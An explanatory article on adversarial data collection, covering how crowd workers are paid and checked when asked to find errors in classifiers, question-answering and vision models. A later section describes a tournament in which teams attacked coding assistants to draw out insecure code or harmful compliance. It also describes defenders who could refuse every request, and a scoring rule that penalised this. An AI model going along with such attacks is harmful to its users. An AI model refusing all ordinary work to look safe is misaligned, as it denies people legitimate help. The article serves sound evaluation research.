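# Asking crowd workers to find a model's errors: task design, instructions and quality control

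## Why people are asked to look for a model's errors

Adversarial data collection means asking or paying people to find inputs that make an AI model fail, and keeping those inputs. These people are often crowd workers, recruited by researchers and companies through an online platform to do short paid tasks. One worker might look for a hateful web page that an automatic filter lets through. Another might read a paragraph and write a question about it that a question-answering system gets wrong. Developers then use these inputs to train a better model or test the next one. In standard data collection, workers write questions or label texts without seeing a model, and developers measure a model on the resulting data afterwards.

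Asking people to look for a model's errors overlaps with red teaming, which means probing an AI system to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour. But in adversarial data collection, any wrong answer is enough. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2011 to 2022 and used models that current systems have long surpassed, so the experiments are better evidence about people and task design than about what AI can do.

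### What counts as an adversarial example

In much of machine learning, programs compute adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes inputs made by adding a small, deliberately worst-case change to an item from a dataset, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The change to a picture can be too small for people to see. In an example from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network recognises a panda in the original picture but gives a different answer for the altered copy. Readers can see a changed word, so programs that attack text work under a different restriction. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, which rewords an existing text while keeping its meaning, its grammar and the category that human readers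 would give it.

People who look for a model's errors choose or write inputs because the model answers them wrongly, while people can still answer them correctly. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a web platform for this work, defines such an adversarial example as one that the target model will misclassify "but that another person will not". Without the second condition, an unanswerable question or a wrongly labelled one would qualify. For an altered image such as the panda, closeness to the original shows that the correct label hasn't changed, but a person looking for errors usually has no original to compare with. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) therefore uses the answers of both people and models to measure how adversarial a question is. That measure can change over time, since a question that one year's models get wrong may be easy for the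 next year's.

### Why random checking fails

The obvious way to find a model's errors is to draw some of its outputs at random and have people check them. In 2011 Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, showed how badly this can go, using the case of a firm that keeps advertisements off hateful web pages. Suppose that 0.1% of pages are hateful and that the firm's classifier is right 95% of the time on hateful pages and 95% of the time on harmless ones. (The paper prints "95% error rate", an evident slip for accuracy.) Now take 20,000 random pages:

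- 20 are hateful. The classifier catches 19 and misses 1.
- 19,980 are harmless. The classifier wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 999.

So the checkers read about 20,000 pages to find one missed hateful page, and they also find about 1,000 false alarms. In general, the number of pages per missed page is 1 / (p × e), where p is the share of hateful pages and e is the classifier's error rate on them. A better classifier makes the search longer, and at 99% accuracy it takes 100,000 pages. Skipping the flagged pages barely helps, because the missed page is among the 18,982 of the 20,000 that the classifier passes as harmless. Careful labelling often takes more than one reader per page, which multiplies the number of readings.

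The firm could ignore such a rare error if it checked only a few thousand pages, but at a billion pages the same rates let 50,000 hateful ones through. The firm may also never learn that a hateful page got past its filter. A bank, by contrast, eventually hears from the customer about a fraudulent card payment, as Attenberg and colleagues point out.

A common way to save labour is to read only the pages on which the model is uncertain. A classifier typically gives each page a score, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for hateful, and labels the page hateful if the score is above a threshold, called the decision boundary. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) defines uncertainty sampling as picking the items about which the current model is most uncertain, and these are usually close to the boundary. Many errors turn up there, and they are useful for adjusting the boundary,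 but their scores are only slightly on the wrong side of it. A hateful page with a score of 0.02 is so far down the queue that the budget runs out long before anyone reads it.

An input like that, on which a model is confident but wrong, is usually called an unknown unknown. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels light-furred dogs as cats with high confidence. According to the same paper, confident errors are a sign of a defect only when they are more frequent than the model's stated confidence implies. A model that is 95% confident in each of a hundred answers should get about five of them wrong.

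People can look for errors where the score doesn't indicate them, because they can think about what the model's builders forgot. Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves as a real and very rare form of hate speech. Someone who thinks of it can look for such a page in minutes, while a random sample might never contain one. Because the search is directed, however, a hundred failures found by determined workers show that the failures exist and perhaps what they have in common, but not how often the model errs in ordinary use.

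### Who does the work, and what they are asked for

For two decades, Amazon's marketplace Mechanical Turk was the best-known source of crowd workers. Businesses could use it, in Amazon's description, to break a large manual project into "microtasks" for people working over the internet. A requester posted a task with a price and paid the worker after accepting the result. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), typical tasks paid a few cents, and Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. Krista Pawloski, who started working there in 2008, writes in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that requesters could refuse to pay for finished work without consequence. She cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of the workers earned less than the US minimum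 wage of $7.25 an hour.

Amazon closed the Mechanical Turk marketplace on September 30, 2026. Competitors such as Prolific, Appen and Mercor had already taken much of the business, and the newer firms sell access to selected workers and expert labelling. The Next Web also cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to do their tasks. This is a concern for error-finding, because people are hired to do it on the grounds that they may think of something a model would not.

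The three basic ways to ask for a failure are to have workers find an existing input, write a new one, or edit one they are given. Attenberg and colleagues asked for the addresses of web pages, so every failure was a page the classifier could have encountered in practice. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had workers write questions about Wikipedia passages. Writing lets workers try any idea at once, but the text they produce might never have turned up in practice. On Dynabench, some workers edited a sentence from a real review until a model misjudged whether it was positive, negative or neutral. Later projects add an annotation assistant, a generative model that suggests examples for the worker to approve, edit or reject.

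### Two text tasks

Two tasks recur throughout the experiments. One is natural language inference, in which a model reads a text and a statement and decides whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the text "The ferry to Skarness runs from May to September" supports "Visitors can reach Skarness by ferry in July", contradicts "The ferry runs all year", and leaves open "The ferry carries cars". The technical labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers the choices "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither of the two instead.

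Standard data collection made natural language inference look easier than it was. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs in which crowd workers had written the second sentence to fit a requested label. Workers who write such sentences all day fall into habits, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that statements contradicting the text tended to contain negation, while statements it supported tended to refer to people in gender-neutral words. A model can exploit these habits to score well on new items from the same source without relating the two sentences. Researchers therefore stopped trusting the high scores, which gave them another reason to ask people for failures, besides the rarity of confident errors. By 2021, Kiela and colleagues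 report, models that exceeded 90% on SNLI could not pass 50% on the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, where workers had written each statement to fool a model. Part of that gap comes from selection, because the test consists of items that similar models had already failed.

Extractive question answering asks a model to mark the answer to a question inside a passage. Suppose the passage reads: "Fire destroyed the mill at Harnby on 5 May 1911. Ada Collis, who had bought the ruin for ninety pounds, reopened it on 5 May 1913." The answer to "Who reopened the mill?" is "Ada Collis". The standard dataset, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), contains 107,785 questions and answers that crowd workers wrote about 536 Wikipedia articles.

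Two people may mark slightly different stretches of text and both be right, so researchers measure partial agreement, usually with the word-overlap F1 score. It ignores word order, punctuation and articles, and equals 2c / (m + n), where m is the number of words in the model's answer, n is the number in the human answer, and c is the number they share. (This is the harmonic mean of precision, c/m, and recall, c/n.) Scores range from 0 for answers with no shared words to 1 for identical answers. Bartolo and colleagues counted the model as right whenever the score exceeded 40%. If the worker marked "New York" and the model returned "New York City", the score was 4/5, or 80%, so the model counted as right and the worker had to try again.

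The threshold is a compromise, and the Harnby passage shows how it can go wrong in both directions. A model that answers "Ada Collis, who had bought the ruin for ninety pounds" has given the right name, but it scores 4/11, about 36%, and counts as beaten. A model that answers "5 May 1911" when asked when the mill reopened is two years out, but it scores 67% and counts as right because two of the three words match the correct date. A second person can catch the first mistake but never sees the second, because the worker has been told that the attempt failed.

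### A live model, or filtering afterwards

In Bartolo and colleagues' set-up, called a model in the loop, the model answered while the worker was still writing. They distinguish this from adversarial filtering, in which a program removes the examples that are easy for a model after the whole dataset has been created. With filtering, the people or programs that supply the examples need not have seen the model. According to *HellaSwag* (2019), the dataset SWAG was built by having a language model generate possible endings and a program select those that fooled another model. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) drops the test questions that all the leading open models answer correctly with confidence above 0.8, except for a random tenth of them.

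Filtering takes little labour but can only select from existing examples, whereas a worker with a live model can follow up a discovery by writing new ones. One writer for *Adversarial NLI* had a text about a journalist's assassination and wrote that another individual "laid waste to" him. The model classified this as neither supported nor contradicted by the text, and the writer guessed that it had not recognised the phrase. The writer could then test that guess with another idiom.

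Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested both methods as ways of making harder tests. To filter a dataset, they trained many weak classifiers on random portions of it, using one chosen model's internal representation of each example, dropped the examples that the classifiers predicted reliably, and repeated the process. On MNLI, an inference dataset where most of their models scored between 80% and 90%, no model scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, and guessing gives about 33%. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filtering model. Human annotators were also more likely to have disagreed on the examples that survived. In smaller comparisons on two datasets from live collection, every model scored lower, and there were signs that the model the workers had written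 against lost more than it otherwise would have. With both methods, then, the resulting test depends on the model used to build it.

Projects have since used the live check with experts too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions written by specialists. The organisers rejected any submitted question that current language models answered correctly, and human reviewers then looked at the rest.

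### From an apparent failure to a usable one

A wrong label looks like a model error, because in both cases the model and the label disagree. Careful projects therefore have one worker, the writer, compose the example and a different worker, the verifier, check its label or answer. A disagreement between model and writer is called an apparent failure until it is checked, and a validated failure once verifiers confirm that the model was wrong. The validated model error rate is the percentage of all collected examples that are validated failures. In *Adversarial NLI*, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of examples and the validated rate was 9.52%, so verifiers confirmed only about half of the apparent failures.

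Nie and colleagues used the collected examples for both training and testing. Their training data also included examples that the model had answered correctly, which nobody had verified, and they accepted the resulting noise. Their test sets contained only validated failures, because a wrong label there would count correct answers as errors. Such a test set cannot be used to evaluate the model that the writers worked against. In the first round, which targeted a single model, that model scored zero because the test set contained only examples it had answered incorrectly.

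## Paying workers for the errors that matter

A firm that pays people to find errors has to decide which errors it wants. Little happens when an advertising filter flags a harmless page, but if it passes a hateful one, a client's advertisement may appear on that page. False alarms are much easier to find, so a firm that pays the same for every error will mostly pay for false alarms. *Beat the Machine* went through four designs before its payments steered workers towards hateful pages that the classifier was confident were harmless.

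### Four designs for one task

In the first design, Attenberg and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk for the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had misclassified. Trusted judges labelled the pages, and the system compared their labels with the classifier's. To make cheating harder, the researchers recruited the judges separately, some through the freelance site oDesk and some as student interns. But the verdicts took between a few minutes and a few hours, and until then workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well.

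The second design therefore ran the classifier as soon as a worker entered an address, showed its answer and asked whether the worker agreed. A worker who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which were converted to cash once the judges confirmed the error. Waiting became less of a problem, but two others appeared.

Workers sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful. These were easy to find. In the earlier example of 20,000 random pages, 98% of the flagged pages are false alarms, while the classifier misses only one hateful page. If both kinds of error earn the same bonus, hardly anyone will look for the missed pages.

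Some workers also submitted random addresses and claimed every time that the classifier was wrong. This took them only a few seconds per page, and a rejected claim carried no penalty. Suppose the judges wrongly accepted 2% of such claims. At 50 cents per accepted claim, a random address would then earn 1 cent on average, five times the guaranteed fifth of a cent.

For the third design, Attenberg and colleagues split the task in two. One group of workers looked for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless, and the other looked for harmless pages that it flagged as offensive. Workers found the narrower tasks easier to understand, and the system could reject many useless submissions without a judge. For instance, if the task was to find missed hate speech, the system could reject any page that the classifier clearly labelled as hate speech. But a worker could still submit a random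 harmless page and call it hateful, so the scheme depended on careful judges.

The fourth design scaled the bonus with the classifier's confidence. An error made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, shown to the worker as 1,000 points, and an error at 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Workers also earned a small bonus for pages that the classifier got right but was unsure about, such as a hateful page that it rated 60% likely to be hateful. The scaled bonus has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. A judge's mistake now costs the most money on pages that the classifier is sure about, which include most random harmless pages.

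### What an hour of searching pays

The effect of scaling the bonus depends on how long each kind of error takes to find. The simplest rule that fits the description pays 50 cents × |y − s|, where s is the classifier's score from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a hateful page and 0 for a harmless one. The invented hourly figures below are for a worker who can spend an hour either on near misses, where the classifier is 55% confident in its wrong answer, or on errors at full confidence. They assume that the judges confirm 80% of both, and they leave out the tiny payment per address.

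| | Near misses | Fully confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted in an hour | 15 | 10 |
| Confirmed by the judges | 12 | 8 |
| Expected pay, flat bonus of 50 cents | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| Expected pay, scaled bonus | $3.30 | $4.00 |

The worker does better with near misses under the flat bonus and with confident errors under the scaled one, but the scaled bonus favors confident errors only slightly. A classifier that chooses between two labels is always at least 50% confident in its choice, so this rule never pays more than twice as much for a confident error as for a near miss. In the example, near misses become the better choice again if a confident error takes more than about 1.8 times as long to find. A steeper rule, which paid nothing at 50% confidence and rose evenly to 50 cents at 100%, would pay 5 cents for the near miss and make a confident error worth finding even if it took up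 to ten times as long. The actual rule may have been closer to this, since Attenberg and colleagues call the reward for low-confidence errors small.

### What the workers found

Attenberg and colleagues tried the final design on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared it with stratified random sampling, the usual way to check such a system. For the stratified sample, they divided the range of the classifier's scores into equal intervals and drew the same number of pages from each. Stratified sampling finds more errors than plain random sampling because it includes many more of the uncertain pages.

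For adult content, checkers found errors in 16% of the pages in the stratified sample, while more than 25% of the workers' submissions were errors. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. Most errors in the sample lay close to the decision boundary, whereas in a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had passed the page as harmless with 100% confidence. The paper points out that a sampler could find errors in a higher percentage of pages by drawing more uncertain ones, but it would then find even fewer confident errors.

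The percentages leave out what the workers cost. In a talk the same year, *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) put the price of a student intern at $15 an hour for labelling 200 websites, or 7.5 cents each. At that rate, an adult-content error from the stratified sample costs about 47 cents (6.25 pages to read), while one from the workers costs about 30 cents in checking plus a bonus of up to 50 cents. A hate-speech error costs about 83 cents from the sample and at most 78 cents from the workers. So the workers' errors weren't clearly cheaper, and the case for paying them rests on the confident errors, which sampling rarely finds. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), a later project on the same problem, includes cost in its measure of success, which gives each confident error a value of 1 and subtracts a fixed cost for every action by a worker.

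### Whether the errors form patterns

Unrelated errors would be of little use to the firm, since fixing one would not help fix the others. To test whether the workers' errors had something in common, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on only the pages the workers had found, to separate missed offensive pages from false alarms. They tested it by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, with a different part held out each time. The new classifier did well. A second one, trained and tested the same way on errors from the stratified sample, did less well, and neither was much use on the errors used to train the other. The researchers concluded that the workers had found whole kinds of pages that the original classifier systematically got wrong, and that sampling had found different errors.

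The second conclusion is safer. The test for patterns has a weakness. The original classifier got every page in the collection wrong, so a new classifier could score perfectly by learning to imitate the original and reversing its answers. This would be easier on confident errors than on near misses, which might explain some of the difference between the two collections.

The patterns may also come partly from the workers. According to Ipeirotis, people who found a gap in the model kept probing it, for example with multilingual pornography. If fifty submissions exploit the same gap, a classifier trained on forty of them will recognise the other ten, however small the gap is. Ipeirotis had already seen misleading results from cross-validation in an earlier project, where workers were paid to find example pages on a topic but not rewarded for finding anything new. Their submissions grew more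 alike, and the resulting classifier looked excellent in cross-validation but failed on kinds of page that nobody had submitted.

Ipeirotis revised the scheme to pay less for repeated kinds of error. A confident error earned a high reward only if the researchers didn't already expect the classifier to fail on that page. An expected confident error earned a medium reward, and a page on which the classifier was uncertain earned a low one. Ipeirotis also planned to estimate how common each new kind of error was on the web and to pay more for the common ones. This would address a problem with all four designs, which can pay as much for a strange page that nobody visits as for one that thousands of people see.

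In a later interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described using the approach with financial analysts, who were asked to think of kinds of misconduct that a detection system might miss.

### Paying people when nobody knows the right answer

All of these schemes need trusted people to read the submissions, and a bad payment rule can make their work less reliable too. Ipeirotis gives the example of a collection of websites, 85% of them suitable for everyone and 15% pornographic. A labeller who marks every site as suitable without opening it is wrong 15% of the time. An honest labeller who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time, so a bonus for raw accuracy would favour the cheat. Ipeirotis instead scores labellers by how much one can learn about a site from their labels, which for the cheat is nothing. He also argues against paying everyone above a fixed standard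 the same amount, because good workers then have no reason to exceed it, and useful workers just below it lose their jobs.

In *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning*, Yadav, Tomar and colleagues (2024) describe a game that uses no judges during play. They call their method gamified adversarial prompting. A player sees a picture, asks a question that the model might get wrong, and marks the model's answer "Correct" or "Wrong". After "Correct" the player may ask another question, and after "Wrong" the game moves on to the next picture. A session has ten pictures, with at most 120 seconds for each.

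Five of the ten pictures are simple, and the model should make almost no mistakes of its own on them. The researchers chose 1,000 such pictures, each with at most two objects, after checking by hand that the model could describe them completely and correctly. The system sometimes instructs the model to slip a small inaccuracy into its answer about one of these pictures, and the player earns 20 points for each planted error marked "Wrong". The other five pictures are more complex, and the player earns no points on them because the system has no correct answers to check against. Since players aren't told which pictures can earn points, they should judge all ten with the same care.

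The simple pictures also show how far to trust a player. Let r be the share of answers with a planted error, h the share of those errors that the player marks "Wrong", and f the share of correct answers that the player marks "Wrong". The probability that a "Wrong" from this player is justified is then

rh / (rh + (1 − r)f).

If half the answers contain a planted error, and a player rejects 90% of those and 10% of the correct answers, then 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%, of the answers the player rejects contain an error. For a player who marks everything "Wrong", the figure is 50%. Yadav and colleagues kept a question about a complex picture when this estimate was above 80%.

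Marking every answer "Wrong" also scores poorly, because a "Wrong" mark ends the turn. If half the answers contain planted errors, this strategy earns about 50 of the 100 points available in a session. A careful player who has time for three questions per picture and stops at the first planted error earns about 87.

The estimate assumes, as Yadav and colleagues state openly, that a "Wrong" is as reliable on a complex picture as on a simple one. This can fail even if the player is equally careful on both. Suppose the player with the 90% estimate moves to complex pictures, where the model gets only 20% of its answers wrong. The same formula then gives 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%, which is below the 80% threshold, but the system would still use the 90% estimate and accept the question. Complex pictures are probably also harder to judge. The threshold therefore filters out some of the questions the model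 answered correctly but not all of them, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. In-house experts later wrote the correct answers for the questions that went into the dataset.

Players are also told to find questions that the model gets wrong, but they score points by noticing planted errors, so their best strategy is to ask questions whose answers are easy to check. A player who works this out will ask questions such as how many dogs are in the picture, which the model will usually answer correctly.

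The researchers worried that players might learn to tell the two kinds of picture apart and enter nonsense for the ones that don't count. They report finding no sign of this in manual checks over time. They also make the two sets more alike by moving a complex picture into the simple set once the model has trained on more than ten useful questions about it.

The game ran inside the messaging app Telegram, offered $150 in cash to top-ranking players and promised cryptocurrency later. It attracted more than 50,000 participants within weeks, but about 70% of accounts showed no weekly activity. Yadav and colleagues suspect that many of these belonged to programs that do the minimum to qualify for free cryptocurrency. When participants marked answers "Wrong" on the simple pictures, 35% of them were right at least 90% of the time, while about 26% were right at most 10% of the time. Yadav and colleagues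 take this split as evidence that the difficulty was well chosen. Because the game offered prizes, careless or insincere play is at least as likely to explain the second group's low accuracy.

### Points for finding misclassified photographs

CATS4ML, an open competition that Google researchers ran in early 2021, returned to searching for existing material. Participants looked through the Open Images Dataset, a public collection of photographs with machine-made labels, for pictures that image classifiers would get wrong. They submitted each picture with one of 24 labels, such as "bird", "muffin" or "nurse". A submission scored when human raters disagreed with the average score of several models (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021, *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*). The same photograph could score under two labels. The organisers' slides, *CATS4ML* (2021), include a picture that the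 models labelled a doughnut and the raters labelled a bagel, so it counted as an error under both. Much like the workers in the first design of *Beat the Machine*, participants had to wait for their results, which came when the leaderboard updated.

*Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) analysed 10,668 valid, distinct pairs of image and label, drawn from more than 14,000 that ten people submitted. More than a quarter were for "bird", and only 45 were for "nurse". The organisers had asked for pictures that people can interpret reliably, but for 38.5% of the pairs the raters didn't reach a two-thirds majority either way. The researchers ran six Google classifiers on the pairs with a clear human answer. All six classified 27.2% of these correctly, and all six got 10.8% wrong. Of all 10,668 pairs, about 45% had a clear answer that at least one classifier got wrong,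 and just under 7% had one that all six got wrong.

The raters' answers also depended on the question they were asked. One group was asked whether the label applied to the picture, and another whether the machine's answer was correct. The possible outcomes were "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", and they differed between the groups for 35.8% of the 8,326 picture-label pairs that both saw. Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no, so the wording mostly affected whether the outcome was ambiguous. In a competition that scores by human consensus, a participant's points can therefore depend on the wording of a question that the participant never sees.

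### Scoring whole teams

*Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent competition, an Amazon tournament between university teams. Five attacking teams built programs that tried to draw unsafe answers from the coding assistants of five defending teams. An automatic scanner looked for security flaws in the code that the assistants wrote. If it found none, three human experts decided by majority vote whether the assistant had gone along with a harmful request.

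A team with one successful trick could have repeated it in every conversation. To prevent this, the organisers multiplied each attacker's success rate by a diversity score from 0 to 100 and divided by 100. An attacker with a 60% success rate and a diversity score of 50 would get 30 points, while one with a 40% success rate and a diversity score of 90 would get 36. The diversity score compared the wording of a team's successful attacks because the organisers wanted to reward paraphrases as well, so a team could raise its score by rewording the same trick.

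Defenders had an even easier way to cheat, since an assistant that refuses every request never gives an unsafe answer. The organisers measured each assistant's usefulness for ordinary work as a share of the original model's, and multiplied the defence score by the fourth power of that share. An assistant that was 90% as useful as the original kept about 66% of its score, and one that was 80% as useful kept only 41%. Usefulness above the original level earned nothing extra.

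Even so, by the later rounds the attackers concentrated on flawed code, because most of them found it easier to get than harmful compliance. The workers in 2011 had concentrated on false alarms in the same way. Goyal and colleagues suggest scoring teams by the harmonic mean of their success rates on the two kinds of failure. A team with 60% on one and 10% on the other would then score 17% instead of the ordinary average of 35%, while a team with 35% on both would still score 35%.

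The rankings also changed a lot between tournaments, partly because defenders learned from successful attacks what to guard against next time. If only the last tournament counted, teams would have a reason to save their best attacks for it, and the organisers would collect fewer of them before then. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend counting every tournament towards the final ranking.

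## Writing against a model that answers at once

Workers who search the web for a filter's errors can only submit a page or look for another one. Those who write their own examples can also reword a failed attempt, and with a live model they see at once whether the change helped.

### One session of *Adversarial NLI*

A worker in the project run by Nie and colleagues first saw a text and a target label. The task was to write a statement that really deserved that label but that the model would classify differently. Suppose the text is the one about the ferry to Skarness, which runs from May to September, and the target is "definitely incorrect". A session might go as follows (the attempts and probabilities are invented):

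1. The worker writes "The ferry runs all year". The model gives "definitely incorrect" a probability of 97%, so the attempt fails.
2. The worker tries a less direct contradiction: "Visitors can take the ferry on Christmas Day". The probability drops to 71%, but "definitely incorrect" is still the model's answer.
3. The worker picks a holiday without a fixed date: "The ferry is busiest in the week before Easter". Easter never falls later than April, so the statement is incorrect, but the model now gives "neither" 58%. The worker has fooled it.

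The screen showed the probabilities of all three labels after each attempt. After a success, the worker wrote down why the model might have failed. One worker had a text about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name, and wrote that it was "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The model classified this as incorrect. The worker explained that there were two films and that the year was 2019. (The statement is no longer true, which can happen to any example that depends on today's date.)

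If the model gave the target label, the worker tried again with the same text and label, up to five times in the first round of collection and up to ten in later rounds. Nie and colleagues paid a standard rate, which they raised as the rounds became harder, plus a bonus for each model error that other workers confirmed.

### Three rounds against stronger models

In the first round, workers wrote against BERT, a 2018 language model that Nie and colleagues had trained on two older inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI. For the second round, they trained a stronger model, RoBERTa, with the first round's examples added to the training data. For the third, they trained RoBERTa again with the second round's examples included.

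From the second round on, workers faced several copies of RoBERTa instead of one. Training starts from random values, so two copies trained on the same data make slightly different errors. The system picked a copy at random for each attempt to stop workers from exploiting the weaknesses of a single model. If there are four copies, a phrase that fools only one of them works a quarter of the time, while a phrase that fools all four always works. Workers who repeat what succeeds will therefore increasingly target weaknesses that the copies share. Some failures peculiar to one copy still get through, because the session ends the first time a worker fools whichever copy was picked.

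| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia texts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tries per verified example | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Median tries | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean seconds per verified example | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |
| Seconds per try (ratio of the means) | 59 | 56 | 44 | 46 |

Nie and colleagues take the rising numbers as evidence that the models became harder to fool. That fits the change from the first round to the second, but in the third round the mean number of tries stayed the same and the mean time fell. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia texts, while the third added news, fiction, transcripts of speech and how-to guides. The last column of the table removes most of this difference. On Wikipedia texts, workers needed one more try than in the second round, so the model probably had improved, but they spent less time on each try, possibly because of practice.

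The averages probably understate the work. About one in 5.5 statements collected in the first round was a validated failure, and about one in 12 in the later rounds.

### Questions that have to beat the model

In *Beat the AI*, a worker read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model then gave its own answer, and the worker won if the word overlap between the two answers was 40% or less. Bartolo and colleagues paid $2 for a task of up to five winning questions. They collected questions three times, once each with BERT, RoBERTa and an older, weaker model, BiDAF, all trained on SQuAD.

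| Model | F1 score on SQuAD | Questions that beat the model | Mean time per task | Pay per hour at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5% | 59.4% | 552 seconds | $13.05 |
| BERT | 90.3% | 47.1% | 722 seconds | $9.97 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6% | 44.0% | 686 seconds | $10.49 |

From BiDAF to RoBERTa, the gap to a perfect SQuAD score shrank by almost three-quarters, from 22.5 points to 6.4. But the workers' success rate, which includes questions later found to be faulty, fell by only about a quarter. The standard test therefore made the progress look much larger than it was for someone trying to make the model fail. Because the rate was a flat $2, workers earned about a fifth less per hour against the stronger models, whereas Nie and colleagues had raised their workers' pay.

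Workers beat RoBERTa far more often here than in *Adversarial NLI*, where only about 17% of the statements in the second and third rounds were apparent failures. The tasks differ in ways that favour the question writer. A model guessing among three labels is right a third of the time, but a passage contains many possible answers, so a guess is rarely right. Question writers also chose what to ask about, while statement writers had to write for an assigned label.

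### The same loop with photographs

Workers who wrote the questions for VQA, a widely used set of questions about photographs, were told to ask something that a "smart robot probably can not answer", but they had no actual model to test. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) gave workers the model that had won the 2020 VQA competition.

The worker looked at a photograph, with a magnifier for small details, and typed a question. The model answered, and the worker decided whether the answer was wrong. Having the worker judge the answer avoids the problems of counting matching words, but it relies on the worker's honesty, so the bonus depended on two other people agreeing that the question was valid and the answer wrong. The worker could finish after fooling the model once or after asking at least ten questions, and could skip a photograph after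 three questions that failed to fool the model. Workers claimed 33,074 failures, and verifiers confirmed 28,522 of them. On average, a confirmed failure took 5.25 tries and just under four minutes.

Sheng and colleagues conclude from the validated error rates that fooling a model was much easier with photographs than in natural language inference. But the mean number of tries was almost the same. *Adversarial NLI* averaged 5.7 over its three rounds. The projects may have counted tries differently.

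The live model also changed what people asked. In the resulting test set, 42% of the questions had a number as the answer, compared with 12% in VQA, and 18% were yes-or-no questions, compared with 38% in VQA. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so they are a poor way to fool a model. Questions that required counting objects or reading words in the picture worked well, and researchers already knew that models were weak at both. So the workers concentrated on a few kinds of question, although the answers were more varied than in VQA.

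### Requiring a failure or rewarding it

Bartolo and colleagues kept only questions that beat the model. Nie and colleagues paid extra for failures but kept the other statements too.

A strict requirement wastes more of what workers write. *Beat the AI* discarded 56% of the questions written against RoBERTa, and *Adversarial NLI* would have discarded 81% of its statements under such a requirement. But the total cost need not be higher. Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on 36,000 questions, or 75 cents each, including worker training and checks. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an *Adversarial NLI* example at about $1.00, compared with 50 cents for SNLI and 64 cents for MNLI, which workers wrote without a model. They expect the cost to rise as models improve, because fewer attempts will succeed.

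The requirement also gives workers who have run out of good ideas a reason to write an ambiguous question or highlight a doubtful answer, because they earn nothing unless they fool the model. Workers who can stop after ten tries and still receive the standard rate have less reason to do this. But a standard rate also pays people who make no serious attempt.

A dataset made only of failures leaves out the examples the model could already handle. Bartolo and colleagues point out that SQuAD can be seen as the extreme case, in which an imaginary model is always wrong and every question is included. With a better model, fewer kinds of question are included. Compared with SQuAD, fewer of their questions asked for dates, names or numbers, and more began with "which", "where" or "why". The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged about two, down from three in SQuAD. The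 live model may not be the only cause, since the screen also advised workers to avoid the passage's wording.

### More tries and more feedback

Nie and colleagues doubled the limit on tries when they brought in the stronger model, and a rough calculation shows what this achieved. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of fooling the model, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

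1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the first round, 29.68% of the statements were apparent failures, so five tries would produce one in about 83% of sessions. In the second round, the figure was 16.59%, so five tries would produce one in only 60% of sessions, and ten tries in 84%. The higher limit made up for the stronger model, but the expected number of attempts per session rose from 2.8 to 5.0. These estimates assume that attempts are independent, which they are not, because workers learn from the model's answers and also run out of things to say about a text.

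The limit on attempts also affects variety. A worker who makes ten attempts at the same text may write ten versions of one sentence, and all of them go into the training data if the project keeps unsuccessful attempts. With a low limit, workers move on to new texts sooner, but they have less time to explore and more reason to reuse a trick that worked before. Sheng and colleagues let workers skip a photograph after three questions, so they did not have to continue with a picture that offered little to ask about.

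Feedback makes each attempt more useful. In the Skarness example, the second statement failed, but the worker could tell which direction to take from the fall in probability from 97% to 71%. Sheng and colleagues' workers saw only the model's answer, so they could not tell how close a failed attempt had come. Kiela and colleagues went beyond probabilities and let workers see how much each word had contributed to the model's output.

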